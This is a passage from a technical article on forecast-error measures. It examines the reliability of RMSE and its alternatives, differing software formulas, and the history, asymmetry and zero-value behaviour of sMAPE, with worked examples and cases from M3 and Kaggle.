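| GMRAE | 0.53 | 18 | 0.89 |
| MdRAE | 0.58 | 19 | 0.88 |
| Percent Better | 0.70 | 18 | 0.69 |

The third column shows how many series each measure would need to match the statistical significance of Percent Better on one-year-ahead forecasts of 18 annual series. RMSE would need more than nine times as many. RMSE's reliability was −0.13 for quarterly forecasts eight steps ahead, so a method's rank on one subsample did not help predict its rank on another.

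The measures also disagreed with one another when there were few series. On 18 annual series, the average correlation between the rankings from two measures was 0.34, and the correlation between RMSE and MdRAE was −0.31. On all 90 series, the average rose to 0.68 and the correlation between RMSE and MdRAE rose to 0.79. Much of the disagreement between measures in small tests therefore seems to be noise.

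Armstrong and Collopy also rated each measure, mostly by judgement, on protection against outliers, sensitivity to small improvements and relevance to decisions. RMSE did well on sensitivity and relevance, while Percent Better did badly on both because its score doesn't change when a forecast that already beats the naive one improves. They recommended GMRAE for tuning a model's settings, MdRAE for choosing between methods when there are few series, and MdAPE when there are many. They advised against using RMSE to compare accuracy across series.

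That advice is sound for raw RMSE, but the test does not show that squaring errors is the problem. RMSE was the only one of the six measures that squared errors and the only one in the units of the data, so the reliability figures cannot separate the effects of the two. Chatfield's five series suggest that scale caused much of the problem, and so does a side comparison in the study. Armstrong and Collopy also ranked the methods by Theil's U2, which removes the scale by dividing a method's RMSE over the horizon by the naive forecast's. These rankings almost matched those from the same kind of ratio computed with total absolute errors, with correlations of 0.996 on the annual series and 0.991 on the quarterly ones.

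They used the ratio of total absolute errors to test whether accumulating errors over the horizon helps. Accumulating made extreme ratios rarer, cutting their share from about 2% to 0.3% on the annual series. However, rankings based on a subsample's accumulated errors matched the full sample's one-step rankings less closely than rankings based on the subsample's one-step errors did, with average correlations of 0.51 and 0.77 respectively. For the longest horizon, the accumulated errors did slightly better, at 0.69 against 0.65. This is roughly what one would expect, since a method that is good over six years need not be good over one.

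### Breaking an average down

An overall average can also hide the conditions under which a method does well. Cerqueira et al. compared 24 methods by sMAPE on their monthly and quarterly series, forecasting 12 months or 4 quarters ahead. Most methods scored between 5% and 7%. The neural network NHITS had the lowest average, followed by ETS, an automated form of exponential smoothing. They then recomputed the averages on parts of the data:

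- At the first step, ETS and Theta, another classical method built on exponential smoothing, had lower errors than every other method. NHITS led at the last step.
- On stationary series, which fluctuate around a stable level, Theta was best.
- On the hardest 10% of series, meaning those where the seasonal naive forecast had the highest sMAPE, simple exponential smoothing came first, followed by ETS and Theta.
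- On anomalous values, meaning those outside the seasonal naive method's 99% prediction interval, ETS, Theta and a transformer network all had lower errors than NHITS.

They also averaged each method's sMAPE over the 10% of series where that method did worst, and called the result expected shortfall. NHITS again scored best. LightGBM, a method based on decision trees, came second despite a poor overall average, and ETS fell well down the ranking. The worst series differ between methods, so expected shortfall compares how badly the methods fail rather than how they perform on the same difficult series.

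Their earlier study, *Forecasting with Deep Learning*, compared NHITS with six classical methods on 99,140 yearly, quarterly and monthly series. NHITS had the best average score there too, but it beat Theta on only about half of the series. It also stayed ahead on the hardest 5% of series, though by less than on the whole set. The two studies' results therefore differ on whether NHITS loses its lead on hard series. The studies used different cut-offs, horizons, collections and model settings, so the finding probably depends on such details. Values near zero can also produce a high sMAPE, so some series may count as "hard" only for that reason.

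Both studies found that classical methods did better on anomalies. In the Beijing test, the reversal went the other way. Without refitting or correction, NeuralProphet had the highest pooled MAE of the three models, at 53.4 against 30.5 for SARIMAX and 43.9 for Prophet. On the 158 hours with extreme pollution it had the lowest, at 32.3 against 51.0 for SARIMAX and 50.6 for Prophet. Gondal and colleagues point out that these hours fall in only six weeks, and the figures come from a single training run.

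These breakdowns need care because they select cases by their outcome. A model that always forecasts high pollution will do well on the hours when pollution turns out to be high, but nobody knows in advance which hours those will be. Splitting by forecast step or by a property of the past data, such as whether the series is stationary, avoids the problem because both are known before forecasting.

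### The same name in different software

Two widely used Python libraries document different formulas for RMSE across series. AutoGluon averages the squared errors over all series and steps, then takes the root. By default, sktime's *MeanSquaredError* takes the root for each series, then averages the roots. On the worked example, AutoGluon's formula gives 16.6 for P and 22.0 for Q, and sktime's gives 12.3 and 15.2. P has the lower error under both formulas, but someone who compared P's score from AutoGluon (16.6) with Q's from sktime (15.2) would pick Q.

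The sktime documentation includes an example with two variables measured at the same three times. Their RMSEs are 0.645 and 1, and the function returns the average, 0.823. Pooling the six errors would give 0.842. Users can pool errors across separate series by setting the multilevel option to "uniform_average_time".

A third library, skforecast, lets users choose between a plain average over series, an average weighted by the number of predictions, and pooling, as described in *Time Series Forecasting Metrics*. For MAE, the weighted average and the pooled score are identical. For RMSE they differ, because the weighted average takes the square root for each series before combining them.

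### What a report has to state

For others to reproduce an overall score, the report needs to give:

- the formula of the measure, including the version of sMAPE and the treatment of terms where actual and forecast are both zero
- the number of series, origins and steps, and the total number of errors per method
- whether the score pools errors or averages series scores and, for RMSE, at what point the root comes
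- whether the summary is a mean, a median or a mean rank, and any weights
- the units of the data and any rescaling before scoring
- the treatment of missing values, and which series or extreme errors the researchers left out
- the software, its version and any options that differ from the defaults.

Software can also change the sign or the unit of a score. AutoGluon multiplies error measures by −1 so that higher is always better, and its sMAPE ranges from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 200%.

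Publishing each series' score and number of errors makes several of these choices reversible. If series i has nᵢ errors and an RMSE of rᵢ, a reader can recover the pooled figure from

pooled RMSE = √((n₁r₁² + … + n_N r_N²) / (n₁ + … + n_N))

When all series have the same horizon, the pooled RMSE can be calculated from the mean and standard deviation of the series RMSEs, using the identity above. The mean alone is not enough. For SARIMAX in Beijing, where the weeks were nearly equal in length, the published weekly mean and standard deviation give a pooled RMSE of 46.8, compared with the actual 46.88.

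## The formula of sMAPE and its asymmetry

Forecasters introduced sMAPE to fix what they saw as a fault in MAPE. Spyros Makridakis argued in 1993 that MAPE penalizes forecasts that are too high more than forecasts that are too low. In his example, an actual value of 150 and a forecast of 100 give an error of 33%, while an actual value of 100 and a forecast of 150 give an error of 50%, although both forecasts are off by 50. sMAPE divides both errors by 125, the midpoint between the actual value and the forecast, and gives 40% either way.

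### The complaint against MAPE

The example changes both the direction of the error and the actual value, so it shows only that MAPE changes when the actual value and the forecast are swapped. For any fixed actual value, MAPE is the same for equal errors in either direction. If the actual value is 100, forecasts of 150 and 50 both give a MAPE of 50%.

J. Scott Armstrong had made a related complaint in 1985, that MAPE favours estimates below the actual values. Armstrong and Collopy later explained that a forecast that cannot be negative can be at most 100% too low, but can be too high by any amount. If the actual value is 10, a forecast of 0 has an error of 100% and a forecast of 40 has an error of 300%. A method that forecasts zero for everything therefore gets a MAPE of exactly 100% on positive data, which, as Hewamalage and colleagues point out, can beat the score of a genuine attempt at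 forecasting. The complaint is sound, but it concerns how large the errors can get in each direction, and errors of equal size above and below the same actual value still score the same.

Even specialists have confused which errors MAPE penalizes more heavily. In *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, Hyndman and Koehler wrote that it was positive errors, but under their own convention those are under-forecasts, so they had it backwards. Hyndman corrected this in *Errors on percentage errors*, a post on his blog Hyndsight, and suggested that they had probably been thinking of a forecast that is too large as a positive error.

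### Versions from 1985 to 2004

The same post traces the formula through five publications. In each, the score is the average of one of these terms:

- Armstrong (1985), under the name "adjusted MAPE": 200 |y − f| / (y + f)
- Flores (1986): 100 |y − f| / (y + f)
- Makridakis (1993), who introduced the name "symmetric MAPE": 200 |y − f| / |y + f|
- Makridakis and Hibon (2000), in the M3 report: 200 |y − f| / (y + f)
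- Chen and Yang (2004), in an unpublished working paper: 2 |y − f| / (|y| + |f|)

When actual values and forecasts are all positive, these differ only by a constant factor. Negative numbers separate them, because y + f can then be close to zero or below it. A few cases show how badly the early versions behave:

| Version | y = 10, f = 8 | y = −10, f = −8 | y = 10, f = −9 | y = 10, f = −11 | True range |
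|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong; Makridakis and Hibon | 22.2% | −22.2% | 3,800% | −4,200% | any number |
| Flores | 11.1% | −11.1% | 1,900% | −2,100% | any number |
| Makridakis | 22.2% | 22.2% | 3,800% | 4,200% | 0 upwards, no limit |
| Chen and Yang | 0.222 | 0.222 | 2 | 2 | 0 to 2 |

Armstrong gave the range of his measure as 0 to 200, Flores gave 100 as the upper limit of his, and Makridakis and Hibon gave −200 to 200. All three were correct only if the data and forecasts are never negative. Chen and Yang gave the correct range for their version and noted that it is undefined when the actual value and the forecast are both zero. They called it a percentage error, although they had dropped the factor of 100. Multiplying their version by 100 gives the sMAPE used here.

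A negative term not only falls outside the expected range but also lowers the average, so a method would gain from getting the sign wrong. Under Armstrong's formula, a single forecast of −11 for an actual value of 10 lowers the average over 100 forecasts by 42 percentage points. Hyndman and Koehler remark in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* that sMAPE can be negative although it is supposed to be an absolute percentage error.

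In the M3 competition, every actual value was positive but some forecasts were negative, so the published scores depend on which version of sMAPE is used. Hyndman's post reports that he could not match them with any of the definitions, and nobody seems to know how the organizers calculated them. The discrepancies are small. With Chen and Yang's denominator, the archived forecasts of the Theta method, which had the lowest published sMAPE, give 12.76% instead of the published 13.01%. Those of two commercial programs, ForecastPro and ForecastX, give 13.06% and 13.09% instead of 13.19% and 13.49%. The order stays the same, but the gap between the two programs falls from 0.30 percentage points to 0.03.

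### The factor of two in software

The early confusion about absolute values has mostly disappeared from current software, but Flores's halved formula is still in use. The *SMAPE* documentation for permetrics, a Python library of error measures, lists four functions with ranges of 0 to 200%, 0 to 2, 0 to 100% and 0 to 1. It credits the halved formula to Makridakis (1993), but Hyndman attributes it to Flores. yohou, a Python forecasting library, uses the 0 to 200 range.

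Mixing versions of sMAPE can reverse a comparison. On series B, P has an sMAPE of 14.8% and Q has 10.1%, both on the full scale. If one paper reported P on the halved scale, at 7.4%, and another reported Q on the full scale, P would appear more accurate.

Readers can often tell which version a paper used. Any score above 100% rules out the halved version. If the paper also reports MAPE and the errors are small, the full version should be close to MAPE and the halved version close to half of it. On series A, for example, P has a MAPE of 2.40% and an sMAPE of 2.44% with the full version or 1.22% with the halved version.

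### Exchange and sign

"Symmetric" can describe two properties of an error measure:

- Exchange symmetry: the score stays the same when the actual value and the forecast trade places.
- Sign symmetry: for a given actual value, the score stays the same when an over-forecast becomes an under-forecast of the same size.

sMAPE has exchange symmetry, because neither |y − f| nor |y| + |f| depends on which number comes first. It lacks sign symmetry because the forecast is in the denominator. A higher forecast makes the denominator larger and the score smaller. With an actual value of 100, the scores are:

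| Size of error | MAPE, either direction | sMAPE, forecast too low | sMAPE, forecast too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 10.5% (forecast 90) | 9.5% (forecast 110) |
| 50 | 50% | 66.7% (forecast 50) | 40% (forecast 150) |
| 100 | 100% | 200% (forecast 0) | 66.7% (forecast 200) |

If the error is a fraction r of a positive actual value, with r at most 1, the term is 200r / (2 − r) for an under-forecast and 200r / (2 + r) for an over-forecast. The under-forecast therefore scores (2 + r) / (2 − r) times as much, a ratio of 1.11 at r = 0.1, 1.67 at r = 0.5 and 3 at r = 1. When r is small, the gap between the two scores is close to 100r² percentage points, or about a quarter of a point for errors of around 5%. In a study where most methods score between 5% and 7%, the asymmetry therefore hardly matters unless the methods' scores are very close.

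Goodwin and Lawton (1999) made the lack of sign symmetry widely known in *On the asymmetry of the symmetric mean absolute percentage error*. They showed that the modified measure treats positive and negative errors very differently, particularly when the errors are large. They also found that in some circumstances a larger absolute error gets a lower score. This can happen even when all the numbers are positive. With an actual value of 100, a forecast of 160 misses by 60 and scores 46%, while a forecast of 50 misses by only 50 and scores 67%. With the 1993 formula, it can also happen between errors in the same direction. If the actual value is 10, a forecast of −11 scores 4,200%, while a worse forecast of −30 scores 400%.

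Anne Koehler made the same point about sign symmetry in a 2001 commentary on the M3 competition. Hewamalage and colleagues go further, calling sMAPE "arguably even less symmetric" than MAPE. Whether it is depends on the kind of symmetry, since each measure has one that the other lacks.

No better formula could have combined both symmetries. A measure is scale-free if multiplying the actual value and the forecast by the same number leaves the score unchanged, as it should for a percentage. If a scale-free measure had both symmetries, a forecast of 200 for an actual value of 100 would score the same as a forecast of 100 for an actual value of 200, which rescales to a forecast of 50 for an actual value of 100. Changing the sign of that error gives a forecast of 150. Repeating these steps, with the actual value always rescaled to 100, gives forecasts of 66.7 and 133.3, then 75 and 125, then 80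 and 120. All these forecasts would need the same score, but they approach 100, which is a perfect forecast. Unless the score jumps as soon as a forecast is slightly off, it would have to be zero for all of them.

Forecasters therefore have to give up either scale independence or one of the two symmetries. MAE has both symmetries but depends on the scale of the data. MAPE and sMAPE are scale-free, but MAPE lacks exchange symmetry and sMAPE lacks sign symmetry.

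### Wrong statements about the direction

Many descriptions of sMAPE assume that it is symmetric, as its name suggests. Two surveys, *Large Language Models for Forecasting and Anomaly Detection* (2024) and *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (2023), state that it treats over- and under-forecasts equally, and the latter adds that errors of the same magnitude make identical contributions. The yohou documentation makes the same claim, but its own example can be used to disprove it. For actual values of 10, 20 and 30 and forecasts of 12, 19 and 28, the sMAPE is 10.1%. Reversing the sign of each error gives forecasts of 8, 21 and 32 and an sMAPE of 11.2%.

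The opposite mistake is also common. For a given positive actual value, sMAPE penalizes under-forecasts more heavily than over-forecasts of the same size, but the permetrics documentation says that every version penalizes over-forecasts more heavily. *Time Series Forecasting via Learning Convolutionally Low-Rank Models* (2021) has the direction right and gives an extreme case, in which the actual values are 1 and 1 and the forecasts are 10 and 1. The sMAPE is 81.8%, although the first forecast is ten times the actual value. MAPE would be 450%, and the paper's other measure, RMSE divided by the average actual value, is 636%.

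The mistaken warning may be left over from the old complaint about MAPE, but it could also come from cases like series B, where Q always forecasts 50. Its over-forecast of 10 at step 2 scores 22.2%, while its under-forecast of 10 at step 4 scores 18.2%. The over-forecast scores worse because the forecast stays the same while the actual value changes, and the smaller actual value gives a smaller denominator. When someone compares methods, however, the actual values are the same for every method and only the forecasts differ.

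In that situation, the asymmetry can decide which method ranks first. Suppose one method is always 30% too high and another is always 25% too low. The second has the lower MAPE (25% against 30%), but the first has the lower sMAPE (26.1% against 28.6%). A method that is too high by a fraction r of the actual value has the same sMAPE as one that is too low by r / (1 + r), so being 30% too high gives the same score as being about 23% too low. Even so, higher forecasts do not always score better on sMAPE when the actual values are uncertain, since the best forecast then depends on the whole range of possible outcomes.

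### sMAPE as a function of the ratio

When y and f are both positive, the sMAPE term depends only on their ratio. Let u = ln(y/f), the natural logarithm of the ratio. Dividing the top and bottom of |y − f| / (y + f) by √(yf) gives

|y − f| / (y + f) = |√(y/f) − √(f/y)| / (√(y/f) + √(f/y))

Since √(y/f) is e^(u/2), where e is the base of natural logarithms rather than an error, the right-hand side is

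|e^(u/2) − e^(−u/2)| / (e^(u/2) + e^(−u/2)) = tanh(½|u|)

and so

sMAPE term = 200 × tanh(½|ln(y/f)|)

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is close to its argument for small values and levels off at 1 for large ones. The sign of the logarithm does not affect the score, so a forecast of twice the actual value scores the same as a forecast of half of it. sMAPE is therefore symmetric in proportional errors, but not in errors measured in units. If the actual value is 100, a forecast of 90 scores worse than one of 110 because it is wrong by a factor of 1.11 rather than 1.10. A forecast of 90 scores the same as one of 111.1, 50 the same as 200, and 10 the same as 1,000.

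| Forecast wrong by a factor of | MAPE, too high | MAPE, too low | sMAPE, either direction | 100 × size of log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 10% | 9.1% | 9.5% | 9.5 |
| 1.5 | 50% | 33.3% | 40.0% | 40.5 |
| 2 | 100% | 50% | 66.7% | 69.3 |
| 3 | 200% | 66.7% | 100% | 109.9 |
| 10 | 900% | 90% | 163.6% | 230.3 |
| 100 | 9,900% | 99% | 196.0% | 460.5 |

For errors up to a factor of about 2, sMAPE is nearly equal to 100 times the log ratio, but it flattens beyond that. Going from an exact forecast to one that is wrong by a factor of 2 adds 66.7 points, while going from a factor of 10 to a factor of 100 adds only 32.4. This limits how much a few absurd forecasts can raise an average, but it also makes them harder to detect from the score.

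The identity also implies that a forecast with a term of s% was wrong by a factor of (200 + s) / (200 − s), so 30% corresponds to a factor of 1.35. If the average sMAPE of several forecasts is 30%, the geometric mean of their factors (the nth root of the product of n factors) is at least 1.35 because of the flattening. For example, two forecasts with terms of 0% and 60% are wrong by factors of 1 and 1.86, whose geometric mean is 1.36.

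### A derivation of the formula

Dividing by the midpoint can look arbitrary. The larger of the two numbers would also avoid an infinite score when only the actual value is zero, and it would also be unchanged by an exchange. Kreinovich, Nguyen and Ouncharoen, in *How to Estimate Forecasting Quality*, derive the formula from an assumption about measurement. The recorded value y and the forecast f, they argue, are both approximations to a true value v that nobody knows. They then ask for the smallest relative error ε that could account for both, meaning the smallest ε for which some v satisfies

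v(1 − ε) ≤ y ≤ v(1 + ε) and v(1 − ε) ≤ f ≤ v(1 + ε)

Take f as the larger number. Then v must be at least f / (1 + ε), or f would be too far above it, and at most y / (1 − ε), or y would be too far below it. Such a v exists only if

f(1 − ε) ≤ y(1 + ε)

which rearranges to ε ≥ (f − y) / (f + y). The smallest possible ε is therefore |y − f| / (y + f). For 100 and 150 it is 0.2, with v at 125. The recorded value is then 20% below the true one and the forecast is 20% above it.

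This argument justifies the denominator, though it supports the halved version, since the 40% that sMAPE gives for this pair is twice the shared error. It also makes exchange symmetry follow from the set-up instead of being a matter of taste. But it assumes that the record and the forecast are equally uncertain. That may be fair for a quantity that is hard to measure, but when a shop knows it sold 100 units, the whole difference of 50 is forecast error.

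Kreinovich et al. extend the argument to measurements that also have an absolute error of up to δ. The numerator then becomes |y − f| − 2δ, or zero if that is negative, so the measure ignores differences of up to 2δ. With δ = 0.5, all of P's errors on series C would count as zero, because each is exactly one unit.

They also use the formula to explain why the geometric mean of two forecasts is often a good combination. They look for the value z that minimizes |x − z| / (x + z) + |y − z| / (y + z), where x and y are the two forecasts, and conclude that it is √(xy). This is wrong because they find where the derivative is zero without checking that the point is a minimum, and it is actually the maximum between x and y. For forecasts of 50 and 200, the sum is 0.667 at the geometric mean, 100, but 0.6 at either 50 or 200. This happens because tanh flattens, so one large ratio adds less to the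 sum than two moderate ones.

### The log accuracy ratio

A small change to that derivation gives a different measure. Suppose that "within a relative error of ε" means between v / (1 + ε) and v(1 + ε), so that the limits are the same factor above and below the true value v. The smallest ε that covers both numbers then satisfies (1 + ε)² = f / y, where f is again the larger number. For 100 and 150, ε is 22.5% and v is their geometric mean, 122.5. ln(1 + ε) is therefore half of ln(f / y), without the tanh that flattens sMAPE.

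*A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection* (Tofallis, 2015) recommends replacing MAPE with the log of the accuracy ratio, ln(f/y), mainly because MAPE systematically selects methods whose predictions are too low. Like sMAPE, the log ratio treats doubling and halving alike, but it has no upper limit. It suits data whose scatter grows in proportion to their level, which Tofallis simulates by multiplying the true values by a random error factor. In those simulations, the log ratio was far better than MAPE at picking the right model. The comparison was with MAPE, so it is not evidence that the log ratio beats sMAPE. When errors are modest, the log ratio and sMAPE are almost the same. On series B, the mean absolute value of P's log ratios, times 100, is 14.9, and its sMAPE is 14.8%.

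The log ratio is signed, so averaging it without taking absolute values shows whether forecasts are too high or too low in proportional terms. The geometric mean minimizes the sum of squared log ratios, which is the property Kreinovich and his co-authors wanted from sMAPE. However, all values must be strictly positive, and a forecast very close to zero can dominate the average. If the actual value is 10 and the forecast is 0.001, the log ratio times 100 is 921, whereas the sMAPE term is just below 200%.

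### When the asymmetry matters

Hyndman writes in the blog post that whether symmetry matters, and whether to work on a percentage or an absolute scale, "depends entirely on the problem". He would use MAPE where it makes sense and otherwise MASE, which divides a method's MAE by the MAE of a naive forecast on past data. He sees little use for sMAPE except for easy comparison with the published M3 results, and even that use matters little to him because anyone can download the M3 forecasts and score them with another measure. He returned to the history in *Errors on Percentage Errors* (2025), an article in a special feature on symmetric MAPE in the practitioners' journal Foresight.

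He is right that the formula alone cannot settle the matter, but the costs of errors often can. *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* recommends sMAPE for stock control and electricity supply, on the grounds that errors in both directions are costly there. If a missing unit costs as much as a surplus one, the planner needs a measure that penalizes over-forecasts and under-forecasts of the same size equally, which sMAPE does not. If shortages cost more, sMAPE is right to penalize under-forecasts more heavily, but it does so by an arbitrary amount that grows with the size of the error. A planner who knows that a shortage costs twice as much as a surplus can weight the errors two to one instead.

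Proportional errors work better when overestimating by a given factor is as bad as underestimating by the same factor, as it might be when forecasting how fast an epidemic or a new market will grow. The choice is then mainly between sMAPE and the log ratio, and depends on how much a wildly wrong forecast should count.

Opinions of sMAPE as a general-purpose measure have varied widely. *Evaluating Accuracy (or Error) Measures*, an INSEAD working paper, judged accuracy measures by two statistical and two user-oriented criteria. It found none superior on all four, but preferred symmetric MAPE and mean squared error for reporting a method's results. Kolassa (2026), in *The Symmetric Mean Absolute Percentage Error*, concludes that sMAPE is "either unnecessary or dangerous" and that forecasters should not use it. "Unnecessary" seems fair for positive series with small errors, where MAPE, sMAPE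 and the log ratio nearly coincide. The danger Kolassa describes comes mostly from series of small counts, in which many actual values are zero.

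## How sMAPE behaves at and near zero

Unlike MAPE, sMAPE usually produces a number when an actual value is zero, but that number is little help in judging the forecast. Kolassa notes that producing a number in these cases makes sMAPE look suitable for slow-selling products.

### Scores stuck at 200%

The size of an error cannot exceed the combined sizes of the actual value and the forecast:

|y − f| ≤ |y| + |f|

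The sMAPE term cannot exceed 200% because the absolute difference between the forecast and the actual value is never larger than the sum of their absolute values. The term is exactly 200% when only one of them is zero or when they have opposite signs, however large the error.

Suppose first that the actual value is zero and the forecast is not. The term is then

200 |0 − f| / (0 + |f|) = 200

If a shop sells nothing in a week, forecasts of 1 and 1,000 both score 200%. The textbook chapter *Error measures* objects that a production planner would care very much whether the forecast was 100 or 1,000. It considers a fixed 200% not much better than leaving out periods with zero actual values, as some software does when calculating MAPE. On series C, P forecasts 1 throughout and scores 200% at steps 1 and 3, the same as it would have scored by forecasting 1,000 at those steps.

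A forecast of zero also scores 200% for any nonzero actual value, since 200 |y − 0| / (|y| + 0) = 200. Q forecasts zero sales on series C and scores 200% at step 2, where sales are 2, and at step 4, where they are 1. Sales of 2,000 at either step would have given the same score.

sMAPE is 200% whenever the forecast and the actual value have opposite signs, which can happen with data such as temperatures, profits or net flows of electricity. If the actual temperature is 1 °C, forecasts of −1 °C and −30 °C both score 200%. In Fahrenheit, the actual value is 33.8 °F and the first forecast is 30.2 °F, so that forecast's score drops to 11%. Changing units leaves sMAPE the same only when zero stays in the same place, as it does between grams and kilograms.

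sMAPE's upper limit of 200 is useful in some tests. NeuroBench, a benchmark for brain-inspired computing, uses sMAPE to score forecasts of chaotic functions. Some models diverge until their output is infinite or not a number (NaN). The limit gives these failures a bounded error, so the benchmark can still average over several series. But the average then can't distinguish a forecast that was somewhat wrong near zero from one that diverged.

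### Zero divided by zero

If the actual value and the forecast are both zero, the sMAPE term is 0/0, which is undefined. A correct forecast of zero sales therefore has no score unless the evaluator assigns one.

Software packages differ in how they handle a term whose actual value and forecast are both zero. In permetrics, the term is zero. Lightning AI's *Symmetric Mean Absolute Percentage Error (SMAPE)*, a TorchMetrics documentation page, gives a formula that keeps the denominator from falling below a small constant, so the term is also zero. The Python package autopycoin adds a small constant to zero denominators, which gives the same result, but has an option to drop the affected terms instead. The R package Metrics returns "not a number" for the term, which makes any plain average that includes it undefined too.

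The Wikipedia article *Symmetric mean absolute percentage error* says that a term whose actual and forecast values are both zero "is usually ignored in the summation". This wording leaves the divisor ambiguous. Dividing by the full number of forecasts is the same as counting the term as zero, while dividing by the number of remaining terms gives a higher average.

Q has two such terms on series C, and P has none. Their sMAPEs, averaged over the three series, are:

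| Treatment of 0/0 | P | Q | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the term as zero | 44.6% | 37.7% | Q |
| Drop the term from the method's own average | 44.6% | 71.0% | P |
| Drop those steps for both methods | 16.9% | 71.0% | P |
| Leave the term undefined | 44.6% | undefined | none |

The whole difference comes from series C, where Q's sMAPE is 100% if the two correct zeros are counted and 200% if they are dropped. Pooling all the errors after dropping those two terms gives Q a score of 45.2%, which puts P ahead by less than one percentage point.

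Counting 0/0 as zero is the most natural choice, since an exact forecast has no error. Dropping the 0/0 terms removes Q's correct forecasts from its score but keeps P's wrong forecasts for the same steps. Dropping those steps for both methods at least compares them on the same data, but the data used then depend on the methods' forecasts. Adding a third method that correctly forecasts zero at other steps could change the scores of the first two.

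The zero convention introduces a jump in the score. When the actual value is zero, a forecast of exactly zero scores 0% and a forecast of 0.001 scores 200%. Two programs that round their output differently could get very different scores for practically the same forecast.

*Phorecaster365* (2026), a design for a pharmaceutical sales forecasting system, requires an explicit convention for 0/0. Where a denominator is undefined, it reports which results are affected instead of silently inserting a constant. This is sensible because a reader who knows how many terms were 0/0 can convert between an average that drops them and one that counts them as zero. If m of a method's n forecasts give 0/0, the first average is n / (n − m) times the second.

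### Small values that are not zero

An actual value does not have to be exactly zero to cause trouble. If a forecast is too high by d units and the actual value y is positive, the term is

200d / (2y + d)

which rises towards 200% as y shrinks. For an over-forecast of one unit:

| Actual value | 100 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sMAPE term | 1.0% | 9.5% | 66.7% | 166.7% | 196.1% |

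A few small values can therefore dominate an average. For example, a house might use 100 units of electricity on 29 days of a month and 0.1 on the other day, when the family is away. If a method forecasts one unit too much every day, the quiet day contributes 85% of the total, although its absolute error is the same as on the other days. It raises the month's sMAPE from 1.0% to 6.5%.

### Hyndman's lubricant series

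Hyndman showed what this does to a real comparison in *Another look at forecast-accuracy metrics for intermittent demand*, a 2006 article in Foresight. His example was three years of monthly sales of a lubricant sold in large containers, with no sales at all in most months. He compared four methods: the average of past sales, the naive forecast, simple exponential smoothing, and Croston's method, which was designed for such series and estimates the size of sales and the gaps between them separately. On the last twelve months, which the methods had not seen, the results included these:

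| | Average | Naive | Exponential smoothing | Croston |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPE | infinite | undefined | infinite | infinite |
| sMAPE | 147% | undefined | 142% | 147% |
| MASE | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.45 |

Eight of the twelve months had no sales. Any forecast above zero scores 200% in each of those months, so its sMAPE is at least 133%, however well it does in the other four. This explains why the three sMAPEs are so close, while the MASEs, which divide each method's MAE by the same number, differ by more than a third.

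The last value before the test period was zero, so the naive method forecast zero throughout, and its sMAPE term was 0/0 in the eight periods when the actual value was also zero. Its sMAPE would be 67% if those terms were counted as zero, by far the lowest of the four methods, and 200% if they were dropped, by far the highest. Hyndman concluded that only MASE gave sensible results for all four methods. But MASE also ranks the zero forecast first, as sMAPE does when the 0/0 terms are counted as zero.

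### The Wikipedia traffic contest

The largest well-known test of sMAPE on data with many zeros was a 2017 contest on Kaggle, a site that hosts data-science competitions. Google supplied daily visit counts for about 145,000 Wikipedia pages and asked for forecasts. The organizers scored entries by sMAPE and counted 0/0 as zero.

After replacing missing values with zeros, Bojer and Meldgaard (2020) found in *Learnings from Kaggle's Forecasting Competitions* that about 26% of these series were intermittent. The M3 and M4 competitions excluded intermittent series, so they provide little evidence of how sMAPE behaves on such data. Business data often contain zeros. In four of the six Kaggle contests that Bojer and Meldgaard studied, more than 98% of the series were intermittent, but none of those four contests used sMAPE.

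The Wikipedia data also did not distinguish missing values from true zeros, according to *Recurrent Neural Networks for Time Series Forecasting* (2019), which used 997 of the pages. Suppose a page normally gets 1,000 visits a day and its counter fails for one day. If that day enters the test as a zero, every forecast except zero scores 200%, including a good forecast of 1,000.

Artur Suilin won the contest with a neural network, which he described in *How it works*. A neural network learns by small adjustments, each based on how a slight change in the forecast would change the training score, or loss. When the actual value is zero, sMAPE is 200% for every nonzero forecast, so a slight change in the forecast doesn't show the network which way to adjust. Suilin therefore trained the network on a smoother version of sMAPE, although the contest still used the ordinary version.

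He also rounded the final forecasts to whole numbers and replaced negative ones with zero. Under the contest's convention, rounding a forecast of 0.4 down to 0 cuts the term from 200% to 0% if nobody visits the page, but raises it from 86% to 200% if one person does. Such rounding can lower the average on pages that often have no visits, which may help explain why a forecast of zero sometimes scores best.

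### A limit on every repair

When the actual value is zero, a measure that doesn't depend on units must give forecasts of 1 and 1,000 the same score. A forecast of 1 kilogram is also a forecast of 1,000 grams, and zero is zero in both units.

A formula that uses only one actual value and one forecast can therefore separate the two cases only if it includes a constant with a unit, such as half a kilogram or one visit. The alternative is to calculate the constant from the series itself, as MASE does, so that it changes with the units.

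### Suilin's denominator

Suilin replaced the sMAPE term with

200 |y − f| / max(|y| + |f| + 0.1, 0.6)

where max picks the larger of the two numbers. Adding 0.1 makes the term slightly smaller everywhere. The floor of 0.6 takes over when the actual value and the forecast together come to less than 0.5. The denominator can then never be zero, and 0/0 becomes 0/0.6, which is zero.

He mentions another option for training, the absolute difference between ln(1 + y) and ln(1 + f). For larger values this is nearly the log ratio. When the actual value is zero, the three measures compare as follows, with the log difference multiplied by 100:

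| Forecast | sMAPE | Suilin's version | Log difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | undefined | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 200 | 33.3 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 166.7 | 40.5 |
| 1 | 200 | 181.8 | 69.3 |
| 10 | 200 | 198.0 | 239.8 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 200.0 | 690.9 |

Suilin's version removes the jump between 0 and 0.5, as training the network required. It does little about the complaint in *Error measures*, since forecasts of 1 and 1,000 for an actual value of zero still score only 18 points apart. Opposite signs also remain a problem, because a forecast of −1 for an actual value of 1 scores 190%. The log difference separates large forecasts much better, but it is defined only for values above −1.

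Both versions depend on the units of the data. For Wikipedia visits, which are whole numbers, a floor of about half a visit is harmless. On series A, B and C together, Suilin's version gives P 41.4% and Q 35.4%. If all the data are written in thousands, the scores drop to 1.7% and 1.6%, because most of the values then fall below the floor.

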